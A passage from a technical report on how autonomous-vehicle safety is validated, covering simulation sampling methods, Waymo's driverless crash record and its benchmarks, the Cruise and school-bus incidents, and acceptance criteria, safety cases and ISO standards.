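Random simulated traffic could provide a rate, but almost all of the computing time would go on uneventful driving. Importance sampling, the weighting method that Liu's team used for Autoware, avoids this waste. The testers draw *N* situations using probabilities *q*(*x*) that favour danger, instead of the real ones, *p*(*x*), and run the controller in each. They then average the results, with the weight *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*):

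crash probability ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ *w*(*xᵢ*) × *c*(*xᵢ*)

Here *c*(*x*) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average if *p* is accurate and *q* is above zero for every situation where the car could crash.

Suppose a team runs 10,000 simulations of another car cutting in:

| Gap | Share in real traffic | Share in test | Weight | Runs | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
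| Over 20 m | 99.9% | 20% | 4.995 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–20 m | 0.099% | 40% | 0.002475 | 4,000 | 8 | 0.0198 |
| Under 10 m | 0.001% | 40% | 0.000025 | 4,000 | 400 | 0.0100 |

The crashes' weights add up to 0.0298. Dividing by the 10,000 simulated runs gives about 3 crashes per million cut-ins. Random sampling would need about 6 million runs, or 600 times as many, for an equally precise estimate. The 400 crashes at the shortest gaps add less to the total than the eight at medium gaps, because the shortest gaps are much rarer in real traffic.

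The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the team guessed which situations are dangerous. A single crash in the top row's 2,000 runs would have multiplied the estimate by about 170. Even with no crashes in those runs, the crash rate there could be 0.15%, which would make the true figure about 500 times the estimate. This matters for learned controllers because they can fail in situations that look easy to a person. Even Autoware, which isn't fully learned, hit a pedestrian who started nearly 15 metres away.

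*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee et al., 2020) describes a method that searches for failures instead of estimating their rate. The method comes from aviation, where researchers used it to find near-collisions in simulations of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For a car, a search program controls disturbances such as a pedestrian's movements or errors in the car's sensors. At each step of the simulation, the program chooses a disturbance and receives a reward, which is lower for less likely disturbances. If the run ends without a crash, the program also receives a large penalty, which is smaller if the car came close to crashing. Over many runs, reinforcement learning or a similar method steers the program towards the most probable way to make the car crash.

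The penalty for unlikely disturbances keeps the search from producing absurd cases. Almost any car will hit a pedestrian who leaps in front of it, but the chance of such a leap might be one in a million. A crash that needs three mild sensor errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 20, has a probability of 1 in 8,000. The program would rank the second crash higher, and that crash is also more useful to engineers. But if the search finds no crash, the car may be safe or the search may have been poor.

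*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) combines a learned search with importance sampling. The simulated drivers normally behave like those in recorded traffic. When a dangerous encounter becomes possible, a neural network sets the probability that a nearby car will make a hostile move, such as cutting in. The researchers weight the results to account for this change in probability.

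The network was hard to train because almost every moment of ordinary driving is irrelevant to crashes, so Feng and colleagues removed the moments without danger from the training data and joined the rest together. Changing the traffic only at critical moments also helps keep the importance weights from becoming extremely uneven, which can happen in a long drive because they multiply over every altered decision. The method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, and they also used it to control simulated traffic around a real car on test tracks.

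This mostly solves the problem of quantity, but the result still depends on *p*, the model of real traffic, and more computing power does not correct errors in *p*. If cut-ins at under 10 metres are really ten times as common as the table assumes, correcting the table quadruples the estimated crash rate, even though the controller is unchanged.

### Whether simulated sensors and people are realistic

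Some simulators avoid having to model sensors realistically by giving the controller the exact position of everything around it. Such a simulation would not have revealed how late the Ohio vans detected a child dummy.

One way to check simulated images is to see whether a controller reacts to them as it does to real ones. *DecoupleGS* (2026) ran UniAD on real images and on simulated versions of the same drives. UniAD's average displacement error was 0.76 metres on the real images, 0.82 on DecoupleGS's simulated images, and between 0.94 and 1.15 on images from three other simulators. *Cam2Sim* (2026) made a closed-loop comparison on a real urban route and found that a driving model's behaviour was closer to its behaviour in the real runs when it was given reconstructed scenes than when it was given CARLA's standard graphics.

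Both results suggest that neural rendering helps. But an average error would barely change if the renderer blurred a cyclist in one image out of a thousand. Developers also tend to reconstruct scenes that suit the method. Cao and colleagues discarded recordings with water droplets or flare on the camera, as well as scenes that came out badly. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it removes the sort of triggering condition that a safety test should include.

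The behavior of simulated road users is probably harder to get right than the images. In a simple replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements no matter what the car does, so replay can produce collisions that would not happen on a real road. In NVIDIA's example, a car changes lanes while a vehicle in the next lane continues along its old path, though a real driver might brake. Replay can also miss collisions that would happen. Wang and colleagues point out that a close cut-in may look safe in a replay, whereas a real driver might brake suddenly or swerve into someone else.

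The usual improvement is a rule that makes each simulated car brake for the one ahead, as in the second version of NAVSIM, where pedestrians still follow their recorded paths. A simulated driver following this rule never looks at a phone or misjudges a gap, so a controller that relies on other people to get out of its way may look safer than it is. For the same reason, a developer who uses simulation to judge a takeover should try several plausible reactions from the other road users.

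### How well simulated scores predict real driving

The direct way to check a simulator is to run the same controller in matching simulated and real situations and compare the results. Research on robot arms has developed useful measures for this. Correlation shows whether controllers that do better in simulation also do better in reality. *SimFoundry* (2026) also measures the size of ranking mistakes. If one controller succeeds in 90% of real trials and another in 60%, ranking the second higher in simulation is a mistake of 30 percentage points.

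NVIDIA researchers have made one of the few such comparisons with full-size cars. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, matched 138 real drives through junctions with simulated versions of the same scenes, using the same driving software. The correlation was above 0.9 both for the distance to the nearest vehicle and for how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. They then used 781 additional simulated scenes to improve the real estimate:

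estimate = real average + *b* × (simulated average in the additional scenes − simulated average in the matched scenes)

If the additional scenes have smaller gaps between vehicles than the matched ones, the formula lowers the estimate of the average gap on the road. For this measure, adding simulation made the 138 real drives as informative as 807. The factor *b* depends on how strongly the simulated and real results correlate. If the correlation is weak, *b* is close to zero and the simulation adds almost nothing, as happened with a four-legged robot, where the raw correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07.

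Sim2Val is a sensible way to use simulation because it bases its estimates on real drives as well as simulated ones. However, some of the high correlation between simulated and real results probably comes from the scenes rather than the controller. Each simulation starts as a copy of the drive it is compared with, so a wide junction produces large gaps between cars in both. A simulator that only replayed the recording would match the real drive perfectly. Luo and colleagues also stress that their method estimates averages, and the average distance to the nearest car is weak evidence about the rare drives in which that distance reaches zero.

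The benchmark scores that researchers usually publish have weaker support. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores for eight models, but both tests are simulated. NAVSIM's collision subscore had a correlation of only 0.45 with the Bench2Drive score, compared with 0.83 for its progress subscore. SafeDrive, the model with the best collision subscore, came fifth on Bench2Drive, apparently because it drove too cautiously. A high Bench2Drive score may therefore reflect fast progress as much as safety.

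In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 versions of a driving model in CARLA. Two open-loop measures from earlier research had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the closed-loop driving score. A new measure that gives more weight to moments when the network is uncertain reached 0.69, which still leaves about half of the variation unexplained. They also compared open-loop measures with real driving, using a radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza and a small robot among mechanical toys. The new measure generally did well there too, but neither vehicle resembles a car in city traffic.

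Larger comparisons are difficult because real traffic never repeats itself. *DriveE2E* (2025) gives this as a reason for not comparing its models on real roads, where no two would meet the same vehicles doing the same things at a junction. A closed course solves this problem because the test team can stage the same cut-in for the simulated and the real car, then compare when each one brakes and how far it takes to stop. These comparisons can expose errors that a pass or fail result would hide. In the J-turn study, for example, the real car completed the turn but leaned much further than the simulated one.

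Track tests can confirm a simulator's braking distances and detection ranges, but not the crash rate it predicts for a whole city. Checking a prediction of one serious crash in 10 million miles requires tens of millions of real miles driven by the same software, without a safety driver to prevent crashes.

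## Evidence from driverless operation on public roads

In the US, only Waymo has published a driverless record of that size. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Waymo's online safety data. Of those miles, 92.1 million were in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Because the cars had no safety driver to prevent crashes, this record measures their rate of harm directly.

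### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had if they had driven the same distance as its cars in the same areas. It compares that estimate with the number of crashes its cars were involved in, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
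|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes in each row (about 3, 80 and 183) and treat the human rate as exact. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes, compared with Waymo's three or so. With so few Waymo crashes, a few misclassified cases matter, and three more serious ones would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks the crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

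The reduction also depends on the type of crash. These are the main types that injured someone:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
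| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's researchers had found a similar pattern in a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports reductions in injury crashes of 96% at junctions, 92% for pedestrians, and 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The fleet has since driven nearly another four times that distance, and the figures have barely changed.

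Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar from city to city, ranging from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles mostly because the human rates differ, so these percentages depend heavily on how Waymo calculates the human rates.

### How the human benchmark is built

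Data on Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes come from different records. Waymo's come from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order, which covers crashes during automated driving or within 30 seconds after it ends. For years, companies had to report almost any contact, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mile an hour. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the reporting threshold closer to that of police reports. The human data come from police reports, which omit many minor collisions. Comparing the raw totals would therefore make Waymo look much worse than it is.

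Waymo concentrates on injuries and airbags, which both kinds of record capture fairly well, and builds the human rate in four steps.

1. It takes police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, so motorways are excluded.
2. It counts the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes. When two people collide, both of their mileages are in the human total, so both vehicles have to count. Nationally, this raises the rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.
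3. For the injury rate, it allows for crashes that nobody reported. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, which means dividing the reported rate by 0.68. Waymo makes no such correction for airbags or serious injuries.
4. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Suppose the human rate is 6 downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If people do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 60% of its driving there, the fair comparison is 4.4.

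Without the third step, the injury reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The fourth step is harder to check by hand, although Waymo publishes the data for it. This step can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, when robotaxis probably do a larger share of their driving than humans do, so the comparison may well understate the reduction.

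### Independent analyses

The most useful outside check is *Rise of the machines* (2026) by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, who work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. They took the federal reports for July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents on private land and incidents under manual control, which left 736 crashes. They then judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes.

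Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In the study's two-vehicle cases, another driver hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit someone else twice. Other drivers ran into Waymos 40% less often per mile than into human-driven cars. This suggests that Waymos are not causing extra rear-end crashes by braking abruptly, although chance could just about explain the difference. The study included only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether the rate was higher or lower than for human drivers.

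Teoh and colleagues used a simpler benchmark than Waymo's, which did not adjust for unreported crashes or weight by neighbourhood. They found a reduction of only 35% in their San Francisco area, which includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not yet drive. Their human injury rate for all the areas together was 1.49 per million miles, well under half of the 3.77 in Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's latest injury rate of 0.67 is 55% lower than 1.49. This comparison is unfavourable to Waymo, because its figure includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police. The improvement is therefore hard to explain away, but its size depends on the benchmark.

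Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the types of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have. This doesn't require mileage data, so the study could include every company that files federal reports. A much smaller share of the automated cars' crashes involved a single vehicle or a turn across oncoming traffic. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Jang's results can't show that the cars crash less often, but they fit the pattern in Waymo's data.

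### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. At the human rate in their data, average drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, so they would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

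Most of Waymo's miles are more recent, and its cars have since been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. At the same human rate, there would be about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Even two fatal crashes would be compatible with a rate no better than the human one, since the 95% interval for a count of two extends to 7.2.

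Waymo's total of about three serious crashes includes any deaths, so it is unlikely to have had more than three fatal crashes unless some are among the unknown cases. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a lower death rate. Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver, though these figures depend on the simulator.

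### Disputes over Waymo's figures

Waymo supplies the mileage, writes its own crash reports and employs many of the researchers who study them. Waymo responds that journals have reviewed the methods, anyone can download the data, and NHTSA can punish false reporting. This answers concerns about faulty calculations well, but it is less convincing about the underlying data, which even Teoh and colleagues had to get from Waymo. Jang used a language model to read the companies' crash descriptions and found a possible slant. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion from the description in only seven. Favourable wording can obscure who hit whom more easily than it can obscure an injury or an airbag deployment.

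Another criticism is that the average driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a service "safe". Waymo responds that it measures the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A study with the insurer Swiss Re includes a somewhat stricter comparison, with drivers of recent car models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers, only slightly smaller reductions than against all drivers.

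Driverless cars have lower injury figures partly because many of them are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. Among the more serious crashes in Jang's data, 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes in which they deploy have also fallen by 82%. This is convincing evidence that Waymo's cars crash less, although part of the drop in injuries still comes from having fewer people in the cars.

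The objection that the software keeps changing is harder to answer. Waymo pools data from every version it has used since driverless service began. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* puts the total for four cities at 170.7 million miles in December 2025, so the cars drove over a third of their miles in those cities in the following six months. Waymo argues that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes in each part, and that studies of other safety technology also pool versions. Pooling is reasonable for judging how safe the fleet has been, but it doesn't show that the next update will be as safe, and one of Waymo's updates in 2025 was less safe.

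### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was crossing a junction in central San Francisco beside a human-driven car. The human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching more than 7 miles an hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

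Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car moved the second time because its software had classified the collision as a side impact, for which the standard response was to move out of traffic. The software had lost track of the woman and did not recognise that she was under the car, although a side camera showed her legs. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but it probably made her injuries worse.

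Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and changed the software so that the cars would stay stopped after such a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one crash per 10 million miles, the 50,000 miles of supervised testing that California now requires would have had only a 0.5% chance of including one. A safety driver would presumably also have kept the car still, which would have hidden the fault.

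California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying among other things that the company had not disclosed the dragging at first. Cruise stopped all driverless operation within days. In 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its federal crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The false reports also matter for crash statistics, because researchers depend on companies to describe their own crashes.

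### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In August 2025, Waymo finished a software release that changed how its cars predict other road users' intentions. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions meant that a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on. The feature and the stopping rule were each reasonable, but combined with the new predictions they produced dangerous behaviour.

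On 22 September, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its far side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by then and was adding about two million a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

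Waymo's engineers identified the cause of the illegal school bus passing in October and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software was therefore already installed when the company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, and the recall consisted of formally reporting the defect. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

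Waymo tested its software on Austin's own school buses in December, but the incidents continued, and the school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, as Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The latest, on 12 January, had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the same bus.

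On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

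Crash statistics would not have revealed this fault, because the fleet drove perhaps 18 million miles between the release's wide deployment and the end of the update without a related collision. A track test could also have missed it if the testers had ended each run once the car stopped for the bus. In the Cruise crash, too, the behavior that engineers had to fix came after the car had stopped.

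### Why the record does not transfer

In the harm formula, the probability *p* of mishandling a situation is specific to each controller. Waymo's record is therefore evidence about Waymo's *p*, and it doesn't carry over to a rival's car that looks similar. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a system that combines cameras, lidar and radar with detailed maps, and a separate safety layer that checks every planned path. Remote staff also respond to the cars' requests for guidance. Tesla's robotaxis, which rely on cameras, share little of this, and a language model driving a rented Corolla shares almost none.

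One company's safety record is weak evidence about another company's driverless cars, even in the same city. Cruise ran driverless cars in San Francisco in the same year as Waymo, on many of the same kinds of streets. Using federal data, Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes to be possibly serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. This doesn't prove that Cruise crashed more per mile, because there is no comparable mileage for Cruise and the companies may have reported minor contacts differently. But nobody could have predicted from a good Waymo record that a Cruise car would drive off with a person underneath it.

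Changing the operational design domain (ODD) changes how often each situation comes up and how much harm a mistake causes. Waymo's similar injury rates in five cities are reasonable evidence that its system can cope with a sixth city like them, but not that it can cope with heavy snow, which none of the five has. The first results from a new city are also nearly useless by themselves. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes in about 560,000 miles. After 21 million miles there, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

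Waymo has also had problems at higher speeds. In May 2026, it filed a recall because its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Another recall concerned motorway roadworks (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In six incidents that April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a slip road and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active work lanes, either because they had not recognised the roadworks or because they prioritised avoiding another hazard.

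Waymo restricted motorway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began returning to motorways on 25 June with new software. Its published comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has not yet driven enough motorway miles for a useful motorway comparison. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is therefore not evidence that the same car is safe at 65 miles an hour.

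## How "safe enough" is defined: acceptance criteria, safety cases and engineering standards

A crash record like Waymo's shows how much harm a fleet has done, but someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Engineers call that threshold an acceptance criterion. A closed-course pass is evidence of road safety only if the pass mark is based on the risk of harm, and many pass marks are not. DrivingBench, for example, scored progress around the course. In the J-turn study, Chandra Shekar and colleagues found that the worst setting came out best under a looser score based on the final heading.

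"No contact with the dummy" is a crude pass mark because it ignores how severe a collision is. If two cars each make 100 runs, Car A might touch the dummy twice at 3 miles an hour while Car B hits it once at 30. Car B has the better pass rate, 99% against 98%. But if a real pedestrian would have a 1% chance of serious injury at the lower speed and a 33% chance at the higher one, Car B would be expected to cause about 16 times as many serious injuries. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes Waymo's method, which scores each simulated scenario for both collisions and serious injuries, then compares the combined results with acceptance criteria. This is much closer to measuring harm, though someone still has to choose the criteria.

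### Candidate criteria

The car industry's most general safety criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk, which Koopman and Widen (2024) trace through the main engineering standards in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts. This definition can cover almost any kind of danger, but it sets no numerical limit, so two companies could accept very different crash rates and both claim to meet it. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that a developer therefore needs a more specific criterion to define what "unreasonable" means in practice.

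The usual acceptance criterion is a positive risk balance, which means that the system causes less harm than human drivers would. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017, along with other restrictions that the industry mentions less often. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) works through an example for a Level 3 system that drives in traffic jams. It assumes that human drivers cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours of such driving. To improve on the human death rate, the system would have to cause fewer than one death per 100 million hours. Showing this from driving alone would take about 300 million hours without a death, according to the zero-failure bound.

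Some regulators and engineers think driving as safely as the average driver is not enough, and prefer to compare the car with a careful and competent driver. This standard usually applies to individual situations. UN Regulation 157, for instance, requires the system not to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how testers can turn this requirement into a pass-or-fail test by asking whether a human driver could have handled the same scenario safely.

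Whether a car passes can depend on when the comparison with a careful driver starts. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead of a car doing 30 miles an hour. A careful driver who takes a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop. If the comparison starts when the pedestrian appears, braking could not have prevented the collision, so the car passes even though it hits someone. If the comparison starts a few seconds earlier, the car fails, because a careful driver might have slowed to 20 miles an hour beside the van and would then have needed only about 15 metres to stop.

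Other industries use different criteria, and *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists several. The best known is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". A car that was safer than human drivers could fail this criterion if its makers had left out a cheap safety improvement.

### Fewer deaths overall, more among pedestrians

A single total can hide who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves road deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians. Here is a version with invented numbers:

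| Deaths per 10 billion miles | Average drivers | Careful and competent drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 12 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 90 | 48 | 15 |
| Total | 110 | 60 | 55 |

The automated cars easily pass a test of total deaths against average drivers and narrowly pass one against careful drivers. They fail a situation-by-situation comparison with careful drivers because they kill more than three times as many pedestrians. They also fail a rule that no group may be worse off than it is now. Whether they meet the criterion of "absence of unreasonable risk" is a matter of judgment and would depend largely on the cause of the deaths. If the cars were failing to detect people in dark coats and a better sensor would fix this, the risk would be hard to call reasonable.

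The argument for accepting the cars is strong because they would prevent 55 deaths in every 10 billion miles. Most people both walk and ride in cars, so their total risk would probably fall. But someone who never travels by car would face twice the danger without any of the benefit.

Koopman and Widen would treat safety as a set of constraints that a vehicle must satisfy together. A positive risk balance could be one constraint, alongside risk limits for particular groups and a requirement to obey traffic law. A car that rolled through stop signs would then be unacceptable even if a study found that this prevented rear-end crashes. They point out that NHTSA already looks for specific defects and has not historically weighed them against a vehicle's overall record. Waymo's school-bus recall fits this pattern, since the company had a good crash record and knew of no collisions caused by the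 fault.

Constraints for each group seem better than a total alone, because a total lets a developer offset a fixable danger to pedestrians with benefits to passengers. But they require more evidence. At the average drivers' rate in the table, a fleet would need about 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that it was no worse for pedestrians. If a regulator checked 20 groups separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a car that was no worse for anyone would have a 64% chance of appearing worse for at least one group. Group constraints therefore have to rely partly on scenario tests and engineering analysis.

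*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates global criteria, which cover the vehicle's total risk, from criteria for particular scenarios. A closed-course result can help show that the vehicle meets a scenario criterion, but it provides very little evidence about total risk.

### A safety case for a campus shuttle

Developers combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that may be true or false. Evidence is a test result, analysis or record. An argument explains why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one.

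Suppose a hospital wants to run a driverless shuttle around its campus. The top claim might be:

*The shuttle is acceptably safe carrying passengers, with no attendant, on a one-mile loop of the campus, by day, in dry weather, at up to 12 miles an hour.*

The safety case has to define "acceptably safe". Here it means that the shuttle injures fewer people per trip than the hospital's current minibus does, and injures no more pedestrians.

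The developer tests the shuttle on a closed course, where an adult dummy walks into its path 12 metres ahead while it is doing 12 miles an hour. The shuttle stops without contact in all 59 runs. This result applies to the campus shuttle only if the dummy looks like a person to the shuttle's sensors, the runs are independent, and the campus shuttle has the same software and brakes. If all this holds, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that, under these conditions, the shuttle fails to stop in less than 5% of such encounters.

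That may not be nearly good enough. If people step out in this way ten times a day, a failure rate of 5% would mean a collision every two days. The safety case also needs many other claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the track result adds |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle stops for an adult who steps out 12 metres ahead | Repeated track runs | Support for a failure rate below 5% |
| It also stops for children, wheelchair users and people bending down | Runs with other targets, recordings from the campus | Nothing |
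| People on the loop don't step out closer than 12 metres, or the shuttle slows where they might | Observation of the route, tests with hidden pedestrians | Nothing |
| Hard braking doesn't injure standing passengers | Braking measurements, trials with seats and handrails | Some data, if the team recorded the braking |
| A brake or steering fault leads to a safe stop | Fault analysis, tests with deliberate faults | Nothing |
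| The shuttle stops running when it rains | Tests of its rain detection and of staff procedures | Nothing |
| A software update doesn't make it worse | Repeated tests after each update | A baseline for comparison |
| It injures fewer people than the minibus | The minibus's record, monitored service | Very little |

The passenger row shows how a narrow pass mark can lead to harm. An engineer could improve the track result by making the shuttle brake harder, but a patient standing in the aisle would then be more likely to fall.

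A good safety case also records its defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater, such as the discovery that the dummy reflects radar more strongly than a person does, weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. A rebutting defeater, such as a video of the shuttle failing to stop for a nurse, is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) lists inferring safety from a passed test as a flawed argument. Its example is the claim that a drone is safe because it has passed all the standard safety tests, which ignores possible failures in real conditions.

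### Faults and ISO 26262

Engineering standards set out what a safety case should cover. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, deals with dangers from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug that turns the steering wheel. The 2018 edition still applies, and a revision was at the working-draft stage in March 2026.

Engineers using ISO 26262 list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause, then rate each one for severity (1 to 3), exposure to the situation (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means people can hardly avoid the harm). In effect, they add the ratings, and a total of 10 puts the event in class D, which requires the most rigorous development. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give classes C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

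Controllability mostly depends on a driver. Suppose a fault has severity 3 and exposure 4, but a driver can easily correct it, so its controllability is 1. The three ratings add up to 8, which is class B. Nobody can correct the fault in an empty robotaxi, so the controllability rating rises to 3 and the class to D. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes extending controllability with two other concepts, including predictability, or how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do.

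ISO 26262 doesn't cover dangerous behaviour by a vehicle that is working as designed. Uber's software reported no failure before the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, so eliminating component faults would not have prevented her death. The standard also doesn't explicitly require developers to add up the risks from separate hazards, as Koopman and Widen note.

### Danger without a fault: ISO 21448

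ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this gap. It applies to hazards from "functional insufficiencies" in the specification or in the system's performance. Uber's failure to plan for pedestrians away from crossings was an insufficiency of specification. A camera that can't make out a red light against a low sun has a performance insufficiency, and the low sun is the triggering condition. The car could then run the light and injure a crossing cyclist. The standard suits learned controllers well because it applies to hazards like this, which arise without any part breaking.

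Its method sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. That gives four areas:

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | The shuttle stops for an adult in daylight | A harmless situation that nobody has listed |
| **Hazardous** | The Ohio vans detect a child at only 24 metres | Before October 2023, a Cruise car pulls over with a person underneath |

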